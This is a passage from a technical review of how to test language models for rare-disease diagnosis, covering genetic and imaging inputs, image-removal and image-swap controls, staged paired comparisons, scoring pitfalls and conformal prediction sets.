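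Genetic testing had confirmed the diagnosis of every patient in this comparison, but many patients get no diagnosis from an exome test. In the kidney study in *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization*, only 196 of 966 adults received one. If DeepRare's gain of about 30 percentage points applied only to that fifth, adding sequencing data would help it rank the correct disease first for about 6 more patients in every 100 tested. DeepRare would still produce a ranked list for the other 80, and their doctors would need some way to tell that none of the candidates had been confirmed.

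DeepRare also did much worse on MIMIC-IV patients. Given only phenotypes, it ranked the correct disease first in 29% of these cases, compared with an average of 57.2% across the public datasets and the Hunan hospital. Many of the other cases came from research papers and case reports, which are tidier than hospital notes.

### RareCollab

In *RareCollab*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can combine many kinds of genetic evidence. They used both DNA and RNA data from each of 119 patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network who had since been diagnosed. RNA shows how the body is using a gene, so it can reveal damage that is hard to recognise in the DNA sequence.

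RareCollab first uses a trained neural network and RNA analysis to cut thousands of variants to a short list averaging 44 genes per patient. A small language model, GPT-oss-20B, then assesses each candidate using separate prompts for how well the phenotypes match, the RNA results, earlier reports of the variant, and computer predictions of damage. Each answer is a label, such as "weak", "moderate" or "strong", and a final step combines the labels into a ranking.

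The table shows how often each method ranked the correct gene near the top. All the methods chose from the same short list.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, phenotypes only | 12% | 48% | 61% |
| GPT-oss-20B, all evidence in one prompt | 14% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, phenotypes only | 33% | 60% | 79% |
| RareCollab | 62% | 90% | 94% |

Giving GPT-oss-20B all the evidence at once lowered its top-10 accuracy by 12 points compared with giving it phenotypes only. This suggests caution about pasting every result into one prompt, but some of the drop may come from a change in how the genes were ranked. The model ranked them against each other when it had only phenotypes, but when it had all the evidence it scored each gene separately and the software sorted the scores. The model is also small, and the team didn't run the same test with a stronger one,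 partly because privacy rules prevented them from sending detailed genetic data to outside services.

Part of RareCollab's score may come from leakage. It uses ClinVar, a public database where laboratories report variants and the diseases they cause, and laboratories may have added these patients' variants after the patients were diagnosed. When Qi and colleagues removed ClinVar and similar records, top-1 accuracy fell from 62% to 39% and top-10 accuracy from 94% to 79%. The lower figures better indicate how the system would perform on a variant that nobody has reported before.

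RNA data helped in 42 of the 119 patients. In 16 of them, the DNA analysis had not put the correct variant on the short list, and adding RNA data brought it into the top ten for 14 of those patients.

The study also measured how much agreement between sources narrows the choice of variants. On average, 55 variants per patient had one strong source of evidence, 10 had two and 2 had three. A doctor who looked only at variants with at least two strong sources would have a manageable list but would miss 15% of the correct answers.

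RareCollab can also remove the correct answer. Half of the cases in which the correct gene missed the top ten failed at the first step, before the language model received the candidates. A later step removes a disease if the OMIM catalogue describes a feature of it as always present and the patient's profile lacks that feature. The profile also lacks any feature that nobody checked for, so this step could remove the correct disease because the patient was never examined for one of its features.

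Strong evidence from several sources doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. Qi and colleagues ran RareCollab on 500 patients whose cases remain unsolved. These patients had an average of two variants with strong evidence from at least three sources, the same average as patients with a known diagnosis. Some of the variants in the unsolved cases may turn out to be the cause, but a doctor can't tell from the number of sources with strong evidence alone whether the system has found it.

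## Giving scans or radiology reports to the model

A developer can give a language model the radiologist's written report, the scan itself, or a separate image model's findings as text. Depending on the choice, the radiologist, the language model, or the image model has to find the abnormality.

| Route | What the language model receives | Who finds the abnormality | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
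| Radiologist's report | Text | A radiologist | The report names the suspected disease or omits a finding |
| Image | Pixels | The language model | The model misses, invents or ignores a finding |
| Separate image model | Text or scores | Other software | An error reaches the language model as a plain fact |

### The radiologist's report

Most radiology reports have a "findings" section, which describes what is visible, and an "impression", which gives the radiologist's conclusion. For the boy with darkening skin, the findings would mention high signal near the splenium, and the impression might name adrenoleukodystrophy. To prepare a report for a fair test, a developer should:

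1. Select reports that were available before the cut-off time.
2. Remove the impression, and any disease names in the findings or in the reason for the scan.
3. Keep the normal findings, such as "no mass".
4. Add the date and the type of scan, and give the text to the model with the symptoms and laboratory results.

Language models are good at reading radiology reports. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested five open models on identifying 18 kinds of finding in 1,000 chest CT reports. They scored between 0.934 and 0.992, where 0.5 is chance. Their scores varied more on tasks that used images, and the best score on a set of brain MRI scans was 0.821.

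Many results described as "multimodal" come from text like this. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* (Chiu, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on "complex multimodal medical cases", a phrase from its full title, but gave them only the written case presentations. The imaging findings that improved accuracy in *RareLens* were apparently also written descriptions, since its cases came from published reports and discharge summaries. The scores in both studies therefore partly reflect how well doctors read the scans.

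### Adding history and laboratory results to a report

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, measured how much other information helps once a radiologist has described the scan. Their 301 patients had a liver MRI, chest CT or breast MRI, then surgery that established the diagnosis. The team first gave three models the patient's basic details and the radiologist's findings, then added the main complaint or history, and finally a few relevant laboratory results. The table shows how often each model named the correct disease.

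| Organ and model | Findings only | With history | With history and laboratory results | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| Liver, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Liver, GPT-4o | 64.4% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 81.2% |
| Lung, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 76.1% | 69.6% | 87.0% |
| Lung, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 78.3% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
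| Lung, GPT-4o | 73.9% | 69.6% | 71.7% | 87.0% |
| Breast, DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 60.2% |
| Breast, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 60.2% |
| Breast, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 60.2% |

All three models improved at each step in the liver group, perhaps because blood markers such as alpha-fetoprotein help diagnose liver tumours. In the lung group, adding laboratory results lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini by about 7 points. None of the changes between steps was statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons.

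The lung scores are also less impressive than they look, because 66 of the 92 lung patients had adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer. A program that always answered "adenocarcinoma" would score 71.7%. In the breast group, always answering "invasive cancer" would score 63.0%. The models scored clearly higher than such a program only in the liver group, where the most common diagnosis made up 47.5% of cases.

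A model can therefore score high overall while missing every case of the less common diseases. GPT-4o did not name the correct disease for any of the 24 benign lung lesions, with or without the extra information, while the radiologists named it for half of them. Anyone testing a model for rare diseases should compare its accuracy with that of giving the same answer for every case, and report results for the uncommon diagnoses separately.

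The comparison with radiologists is unequal because the radiologists had looked at the scans and probably had the full medical record, while the models received the radiologists' descriptions. The models' lead in the breast group means little, because Zhang and colleagues marked a radiologist's report wrong if it gave a cancer risk category without naming a disease.

### The image itself

Giving a model the image avoids relying on someone else's description, but the scan still needs preparation:

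1. Someone, or some program, chooses which slices to include. A brain MRI can have hundreds, and a person who picks the three that show the abnormality has already done much of the interpretation.
2. Software converts each slice to an ordinary picture. A CT scan can have thousands of brightness levels and a standard picture has 256, so a poor conversion can hide a faint abnormality.
3. The model processes the pictures together with the text.
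4. The model writes its findings, and then its list of diseases. Asking for the findings first gives a doctor something to check against the scan.

Giving the model the scan itself can add findings that the report left out and provide a reading before a report exists, but only if the model interprets medical images well.

#### CPC-Bench and CaBot

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a large test of medical reasoning called CPC-Bench. They based it on 7,102 clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert works through a difficult case from Massachusetts General Hospital in front of colleagues. The benchmark has 47,648 questions in ten tasks, three of which use images:

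- In visual question answering, the model answers multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from figure captions.
- In visual differential diagnosis, it receives only a case's images and tables and lists ten diseases.
- In the Image Challenge, it answers multiple-choice questions from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 1,021 questions, 230 have no patient history.

The team also built CaBot, a system that gives OpenAI's o3 model two similar past cases as examples and lets it search about 1.6 million medical abstracts. CaBot answered 81% of the text questions correctly, compared with 76% for o3 alone. On the image tasks, CaBot scored 68% and o3 alone scored 67%, so searching the literature barely helped. Much of the gain on text probably came from one task, finding the source of a medical claim, where CaBot's database doubled accuracy from 27% to 54%.

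On image questions, CaBot scored 79% for skin pictures and 76% for microscope images of tissue, but only 58% in cardiology and 58 to 67% in radiology, depending on the question set. Random guessing among the five answer options would score 20%.

Removing important normal findings from the written cases, such as the absence of an abnormality on a CT scan, lowered models' top-1 accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The effect is small, but it supports keeping normal findings when a developer shortens a radiology report.

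CaBot's results on rare diseases came from text alone. Buckley and colleagues gave a version based on the newer GPT-5.4 the referral letters of 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, and it named the specific disease or gene in 63.9% of cases. However, the network had confirmed a diagnosis for only 26 of these patients. For the other 46, CaBot's answers were judged against the network's leading suggestion. CaBot named the disease or gene in half of the confirmed cases, and in only 30.8% of a set of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis. It received only a doctor's description of any scans, so these figures don't measure how well it reads them.

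#### Frontier models against radiologists

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested image reading more directly. They gave models and radiologists the same 50 difficult images, without a clinical history or answer options, and asked for a single diagnosis for each.

| Readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
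| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Models have improved quickly since then. The benchmark team's update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reports a score of 57% for that model.

The newest comparison, RadLE 2.0 (August 2026), covers 200 cases and 16 models and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists', but ranked lower once confidence was included.

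A confident wrong finding can move the correct disease far down the differential diagnosis. The open models and those trained for medicine did worst here, because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

Models do better on some other tests. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a marketing page that summarises a study, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3% on Japan's radiology board examination, compared with 65 to 83% for newly qualified radiologists. But board examinations usually include text with the images, and the text can help a model answer.

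Even the best models make simple visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy, non-medical tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that misreads a scan may therefore not correct itself by reasoning for longer.

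### A separate image model

A developer can also use a separate model built to interpret scans, which processes the whole examination and produces a draft report or a probability for each finding. Software then adds this output as text to the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and the language model ranks the possible diseases.

The main advantage of specialist imaging models over general ones is their training data. Hospitals keep most of their scans private, so general models have had little chance to train on them. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain and nervous system imaging studies. Neuro-VL was better than leading general models at diagnosing, locating and describing abnormalities. It could also compare a patient's scans over time, which would be useful for a progressive disease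 such as adrenoleukodystrophy.

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that drafts radiology reports, also found a large gap. No general-purpose model passed any of the 70 old-format or 16 new-format mock papers for a British radiology examination. Harrison.Rad's developer ran these tests, so independent results would be more convincing.

Specialist training does not guarantee good results, as the medical models in RadLE 2.0 showed. An image model may also have no label for an unusual finding, and would then omit it however clearly it appeared on the scan. In the United States, software that analyses images faces stricter regulation than software that uses only text.

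Passing findings on as text can also hide uncertainty. *RadRef* (2026) checked the probabilities that four image models assigned to findings against radiologists' reports, counting probabilities of at least 75% or at most 25% as confident. MedGemma-27B was confident about 55.2% of findings, with a confident false-negative rate of 17.5% and a false-positive rate of 12.5%. RadVLM-7B had no confident false negatives, but it was confident about only 6.5% of findings.

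Software that turns every probability into "present" or "absent" would force a decision on the 45% of findings for which MedGemma-27B's output was uncertain. A safer format adds a third label, "uncertain", and gives the probability and the name of the image model with each finding. It should also let the language model distinguish these findings from a radiologist's.

### Removing, blanking or swapping the image

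A model can receive a scan and still base its answer on the text. The most important test is therefore to remove the image and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the image may have contributed nothing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the answers with and without the image as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where M is the model, x the image and q the question.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested GPT-5 with and without the images on questions from two medical journals. Without the images, its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions. GPT-5 could evidently answer most of the questions from the text alone.

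The team then selected 175 questions that clinicians said could not be answered without the image. In another test, they replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the correct answer.

| Model | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, without image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
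| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Most models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, even without the image. The answer options probably helped, because GPT-5 fell to 20% when the team replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer without an image, which is what a doctor would want.

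After the image swap, GPT-5 gave the new correct answer about half the time, so it was using the image in many cases. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. Gu and colleagues nevertheless interpret the drop in accuracy as evidence that models rely on learned links between pictures and answers. Some of the replacement images may also have been harder to interpret.

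#### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With instructions common in model testing, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from medical images that were not provided, including brain MRIs and chest X-rays, 200 times for each type. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. If an image fails to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore report a normal scan or an urgent disease without warning that it had no image.

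Four models retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. This figure overstates how well the models can answer without the images, because it includes lucky guesses. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, has yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would score 50%. A model that scored 68% on these questions with the images would retain 74% of its accuracy by guessing.

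Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It never received an image, but it outscored all the leading models on new questions from the same benchmark and outscored radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written.

To create a fairer test, the team removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. The method also removes good questions by chance, because at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. The remaining questions are useful for comparing the three models, but the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much they relied on text.

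Images clearly help in some tests. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models on Spain's January 2026 health examinations. The odds of a correct answer on image questions were about a third of the odds on other questions when the models received the image, and about a ninth when they didn't. The examinations were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, which may be why missing images hurt performance more than in the older benchmarks.

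#### Running the test on a candidate list

For a rare disease system, a developer can run each case in four versions and compare the position of the correct disease:

- **Original scan.** This gives the starting position.
- **No scan, with the same prompt.** The model should point out that the scan is missing. The prompt should not warn it, because Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when told to guess without the image than when the image was silently missing. A warning would therefore underestimate how much the model can get from text.
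- **Blank image.** The model should report that it can't interpret the image. This also reveals whether it responds to the mere presence of a file.
- **Another patient's scan.** The scan should be of the same type, from a patient of similar age and sex who doesn't have the finding. If the boy's MRI helped a model to rank adrenoleukodystrophy first, a normal boy's MRI should lower it.

The developer should also remove the radiology report during this test, or the model could get the finding from it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds another control, in which text-only models answer the same questions. If a text-only model solves a case, another model's correct answer on that case doesn't show that it used the scan.

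In live use, ordinary software should confirm that the right number of images has arrived before the model runs, rather than relying on the model to detect a missing one.

### Shortcuts

A model can also rely on the wrong feature of an image. Zhang and colleagues cite an AI system for detecting a collapsed lung that had learned to detect the chest drain doctors use to treat it. Such a system works well on patients who already have a drain but poorly on those who still need the diagnosis. The drain is also a form of leakage, because doctors insert it only after they have found the collapse.

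If most scans of a rare disease come from one specialist centre, a model could learn to identify the disease from that centre's scanner settings or the text in the corner of its images. It would then do well on new scans from that centre but fail elsewhere. RarelensBench has the same problem with text because it mixes sources. Developers should test models on scans from hospitals that contributed no training data, and include normal scans and scans of other diseases from every hospital that contributed rare cases.

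Age and sex are harder to handle because they are legitimate evidence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models often diagnosed lung adenocarcinoma in middle-aged women who in fact had sclerosing pneumocytoma, a rarer benign tumour that is also most common in that group. They found a similar pattern in the liver, where the models seemed to combine age and sex with coarse imaging features and overlook details that distinguish two benign tumours.

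This is an interpretation of the models' mistakes, since the team did not test it by changing a patient's age or sex. A developer could do so while keeping the scan findings the same. Some changes to the list of diagnoses would be correct, because diseases differ in whom they affect. But if a finding strongly supports the rarer disease, that disease should be on the list for both a 50-year-old woman and a 30-year-old man.

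### When the image and the report disagree

When a model receives both a scan and its report, its reading of the scan may conflict with the report. The report might describe a normal brain when the model detects an abnormality, or the reverse. A simple explanation is often possible, so software should first check that the scan and report are for the same patient, body part and date. If the dates differ, both readings may be correct because the disease has progressed.

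The language model should distinguish a report that rules out a finding from one that doesn't mention it. For example, "The splenium is normal" contradicts an image model's finding of high signal there. If the report doesn't mention the splenium, there is no contradiction, and the image model may have found something the radiologist overlooked.

If the model and the radiologist still disagree, the radiologist's reading is the better default, because radiologists still outperformed every model on RadLE 2.0's main score. But radiologists got 17% of the original RadLE cases wrong, so the system should show both readings, generate a candidate list with each, and ask a radiologist to look again if the lists contain different diseases. It should never average the two readings into "slightly abnormal", a finding that appears in neither.

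The model could also agree with the text and fail to report that the scan contradicts it. A scan request that mentions "known Addison's disease, brain otherwise healthy" might lead it to overlook an abnormality. Hollon found that Neuro-VL resisted misleading clinical assumptions more reliably than leading models from OpenAI and Google. A developer can test for this problem by pairing a scan with a false statement and checking whether the model's description of the scan changes.

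### How a wrong finding removes the right disease

The case of the boy with darkening skin illustrates the effect of a single error. At seven he had adrenal failure, a recent high fever and confused thinking. Suppose a system gives a 50% probability to each of two explanations: either adrenoleukodystrophy, or autoimmune Addison's disease with a separate brain illness caused by influenza. Suppose also that an MRI would show abnormal signal at the back of the brain in 98% of boys whose thinking was affected by adrenoleukodystrophy, and in 10% of boys with the other two illnesses. These figures are invented for illustration.

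His MRI was abnormal. If the system receives that finding, the probability of adrenoleukodystrophy rises to 91%. If the image model misses the signal and reports "no white matter abnormality", the probability falls to 2%, because the system uses a normal-scan rate of 2% for adrenoleukodystrophy and 90% for the other explanation. If the software deletes candidates below 5%, it then removes the correct disease, and nothing on the list prompts the doctor to measure very long chain fatty acids or test *ABCD1*.

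A missing file could have the same effect if the language model responded by describing a normal brain.

The arithmetic was correct, but the system treated the image model's output as if it were the scan itself. Suppose that the image model misses 17.5% of real abnormalities and reports one in 12.5% of normal scans, the error rates that *RadRef* gives for MedGemma-27B's confident beliefs. Its rates on brain MRI could be quite different. The probability of a "normal" reading is then 18.9% for a boy with adrenoleukodystrophy:

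0.98 × 0.175 + 0.02 × 0.875 = 0.189

For a boy with the other explanation, it is 80.5%:

0.10 × 0.175 + 0.90 × 0.875 = 0.805

With these figures, the wrong reading lowers the probability of adrenoleukodystrophy from 50% to 19%, rather than to 2%. The disease stays on the list, so the doctor still has a reason to order the blood test that could identify it. If the radiologist's report were also available, its description of the signal near the splenium would reveal the conflict before the list reached the doctor.

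## Measuring whether the added results helped

Added results helped if the correct disease ranks higher with them than without them, or if the list is shorter and still contains it. To measure this, a developer has to run the model on the same patient with and without the results. Comparing patients who had more tests with patients who had fewer is much weaker evidence, because the first group may also have diseases that are easier to diagnose.

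### Freezing a case at successive points

The basic procedure is a staged paired comparison:

1. Choose patients with a new, confirmed diagnosis, and find the moment when a doctor first suspected it.
2. Cut each record at several points before that moment, such as after the examination, after the first blood results and after the first scan.
3. Give the model each version in a fresh session, with the same prompt and settings, and ask for a ranked list.
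4. Run each version several times.
5. Have graders decide whether each list contains the correct disease, without telling them which version produced it.
6. Compare the lists from before and after the results, patient by patient.

The fresh session matters because, as Zeng and Zhang found, a model's earlier estimate can pull its next one. The boy with darkening skin would give four versions:

| Point in time | What the model receives for the first time |
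|---|---|
| Age 4, first visit | Darkening skin, history, examination |
| Age 4, blood results | ACTH and cortisol |
| Age 7, new illness | Diagnosis and treatment of Addison's disease, influenza, odd thinking, poor attention |
| Age 7, after the MRI | The abnormal signal, without the radiologist's suggested diagnosis |

The last two versions differ only in the MRI, so comparing them isolates its effect. Comparing the first version with the last would mix the MRI's effect with that of three years of new symptoms. The order in which results are added also matters. If blood results always come first, the test measures only how much scans help with what the blood results left unsolved. To measure what each contributes, a developer should test four versions of the case at the same point in time: one with neither, one with blood results only, one with the scan only, and one with both.

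The baseline also needs to be in the same format as the later versions. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, an open model trained to diagnose rare diseases from ordinary clinical text. On records from a Beijing hospital, its top-5 accuracy was 66.9% with the full text and 35.1% with only software-extracted phenotypes. A study that compared a list of HPO terms with a full record containing test results could therefore find a large gain that came partly from the change of format.

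Running a model repeatedly on the same cases shows how much its lists of diagnoses change by chance. When Chen and colleagues ran the RareLens system three times on 500 cases, agreement between runs on whether a list contained the correct disease was between 0.80 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Some patients would therefore appear to gain or lose the correct diagnosis even if no test results had been added.

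McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired outcomes, uses only the patients whose outcome changed. If the added results made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 gains to 3 losses would occur about once in 2,000 experiments.

### Holding back the answer

If a gene report names *ABCD1*, the model can read the diagnosis from it instead of working it out, so the report should not count as an added result. Developers have differed on which results to count.

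RareArena, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from published case reports, has two tasks. In the screening task, each case stops before confirmatory tests, such as genome sequencing for a genetic disease or detection of the microbe in a rare infection. In the confirmation task, each case continues up to the final diagnosis. Routine blood results and scans can probably appear in both tasks, so the difference between them mostly reflects the confirmatory tests.

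The RaDaR team used a stricter rule for 113 patients whom doctors had seen several times without finding the diagnosis. They built a cumulative record for each visit and cut the last one just before a doctor first suspected the disease. An order for a highly specific test counted as suspicion even if nobody had named the disease, since ordering antibodies to *Bartonella henselae*, for instance, shows that the doctor is considering cat-scratch disease. Genome sequencing did not count, because it doesn't point to any one disease. This rule removes the clue that a test order can give, but it fails when nothing in the record shows that a doctor suspected the disease.

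A test of whether images help should likewise leave the imaging findings out of the written case. *MRareBench*, a set of rare disease questions with images, does this so that the model has to get the findings from the picture.

RareLens did not separate ordinary laboratory values and scans from tests that can settle the diagnosis by themselves. Its follow-up stage adds "laboratory, biopsy, genetic, and imaging results", according to the paper's methods, so the large gain it reports is the combined effect of all of them. A third run without the genetic and biopsy results would show how much the ordinary laboratory values and scans contributed.

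### Results of the staged tests

| Test and model | Top-1, before | Top-1, after | Top-5, before | Top-5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareArena, GPT-4o | 33.1% | 64.2% | 56.9% | 85.9% |
| RareLens, full system | 65.5% | 88.4% | 79.6% | 96.1% |
| RareLens, GPT-5 alone | 57.1% | 81.0% | 72.3% | 91.9% |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 31 points higher at top-1 on RareArena's confirmation task than on its screening task, but the two tasks didn't use the same set of patients. Chen and colleagues used 49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases for screening and 22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases for confirmation, so more than half of the screening cases have no matching confirmation case. If those cases were harder than the rest, the true gain for patients in both tasks would be smaller than 31 points, and if they were easier it would be larger. The confirmation score is more informative than the difference.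 Even with complete information, GPT-4o failed to put the correct disease first in over a third of cases.

RareLens comes much closer to a paired test, since 8,307 of its 8,567 cases had data from both visits. Chen and colleagues also define the two rates such a test should report. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong cases that become right, and the degradation rate is the share of initially right cases that become wrong.

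The accuracy figures limit how much harm the new results could have done. After follow-up, the correct disease was missing from the system's top five in 3.9% of cases, so the new results can have pushed it out for at most about 4 patients in 100. For GPT-5 alone, the limit is about 8 in 100. Drops from first place could have been more common, affecting up to 12 patients in 100. The full system had some protection against such losses because it ranked the candidates from both visits together instead of starting a new list.

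*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* used 60 common cases that doctors on the team wrote for the study, and these left almost no room for improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, got the top diagnosis wrong in only one case before the tests and in none once it had basic blood results and imaging. Its list included the correct disease in every case at both stages.

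The same study's 104 complex cases left more room for improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the correct disease in 55.9% of them with basic tests and in 83.3% after specialised tests and advanced imaging. The researchers left out definitive tests, although the last stage included some biopsies. However, they arranged the cases so that the final-stage information adequately supported the true diagnosis. Results in real hospitals are often normal, irrelevant or misleading, so the gain there would probably be smaller.

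RaDaR's 113 patients better reflect hospital practice. In 69 of them, the model named the final diagnosis at an earlier visit than the one at which doctors first suspected it. In 29 it did so at the same visit, and in 15 it had not done so by then. Chen and colleagues also found that each new scan or procedure result, including tissue samples, was associated with 15% higher odds of a wrong list becoming right. New laboratory results had no statistically significant effect, but the study had too few patients for this to be strong evidence that they don't help.

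This study can't show whether added results ever led the model to drop the right diagnosis. The team credited the model with the first visit at which it named the diagnosis, even if it dropped it at the next visit. They also looked for causes only when the model changed from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. A patient with many visits gave the model many chances to guess correctly, and wrong guesses didn't lower its score.

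### How scoring produced an 80% failure rate

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. News reports that models fail at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time are based on this study. The models failed least often on the final diagnosis, which they usually got right.

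The failure rate depends heavily on how answers were marked. Each question had a set of options, several of which could be correct, and evaluators matched the model's free-text answer to them. An answer passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. A list that contained the patient's actual disease but left out one reasonable alternative would therefore fail. If a model judged each option correctly 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would fail about 80% of questions with ten options.

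The same paper reports overall accuracies of 81 to 90%. These can't be all-or-nothing scores if models failed most of the differential diagnosis questions, so they probably include partial credit. The paper's regression puts accuracy about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which would mean very roughly 70 to 80% on differential diagnosis and 90% or more on final diagnosis. The news reports that contrast an 80% failure rate with 90% accuracy are therefore probably comparing a strict score with a lenient one.

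Models did worse on differential diagnosis by either measure. But the gap doesn't show how much the added information helped, because a differential diagnosis question asks for every plausible disease, while the other question usually has a single answer. To measure the effect of the results, Rao and colleagues would have had to ask the same question before and after providing them.

### Why top-k accuracy doesn't measure narrowing

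Top-5 accuracy is always scored on a list of five diseases, however many remain plausible. If the correct disease was already in the top five, the score is the same whether the results cut the plausible candidates from 40 to 2 or rule out nothing. The 25-place lists in Feldman and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation.

A more useful measure is how long the list must be to contain the correct disease for a given share of patients. In RareLens, before the follow-up results were added, the first five candidates included the correct disease in only 79.6% of cases, so the list would have needed at least six to reach 90%. Afterwards, the first candidate was correct in 88.4% of cases and the first three included the correct disease in 94.5%, so two or three would be enough to reach 90%. This is good evidence that the complete work-up shortens the list, but not that laboratory values and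 scans would shorten it without the confirmatory tests.

Giving every patient a list of the same length still leaves out how many diagnoses are likely, which a doctor would want to know. One patient may have a single likely diagnosis while another has fifteen.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of candidate diseases whose length varies by case so that it contains the correct disease in a stated share of cases, called its coverage. Conformal prediction is a simple way to build one. It uses earlier patients with known diagnoses, called calibration cases, to decide how unlikely a disease must be before the software may leave it out.

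Suppose there are nine calibration cases. For each, the developer notes the probability that the model gave to the correct disease before any test results. From highest to lowest, these invented figures are:

0.62, 0.48, 0.35, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.06, 0.01

For 80% coverage, the developer multiplies 0.8 by one more than the number of cases and rounds up if the answer isn't a whole number. Here the answer is 8, and the eighth-highest probability is 0.06, so the set for a new patient contains every disease with a probability of at least 0.06.

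This works because all ten patients, including the new one, can be ordered by the probability the model gave their correct disease. If the new patient resembles the other nine, they are equally likely to take any of the ten places, so they fall in the first eight 80% of the time. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, although better ones give shorter sets.

The developer then repeats the calculation with the test results included. The model is now more confident about the same nine patients:

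0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.64, 0.52, 0.40, 0.28, 0.12, 0.02

The threshold rises to 0.12. The next table applies both thresholds to the boy at age four, again with invented probabilities.

| Candidate | Before hormone results | After hormone results |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a medicine | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Autoimmune Addison's disease | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Excess iron | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Pituitary tumour making ACTH | 0.10 | 0.03 |
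| Familial glucocorticoid deficiency | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All others together, each below 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| **Diseases in the set** | **6** | **2** |

The hormone results cut the set from six diseases to two, and adrenoleukodystrophy barely remained. A doctor seeing it in the set could order the fatty acid test. If the model had scored it 0.10, the software would have dropped it. The method would still have been working as designed, because 80% coverage allows the set to omit the correct disease for one patient in five.

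A real system would need a higher coverage target, which requires more calibration cases. This method needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, only the full list of diseases guarantees the target coverage. Using many more cases than the minimum makes the threshold more stable.

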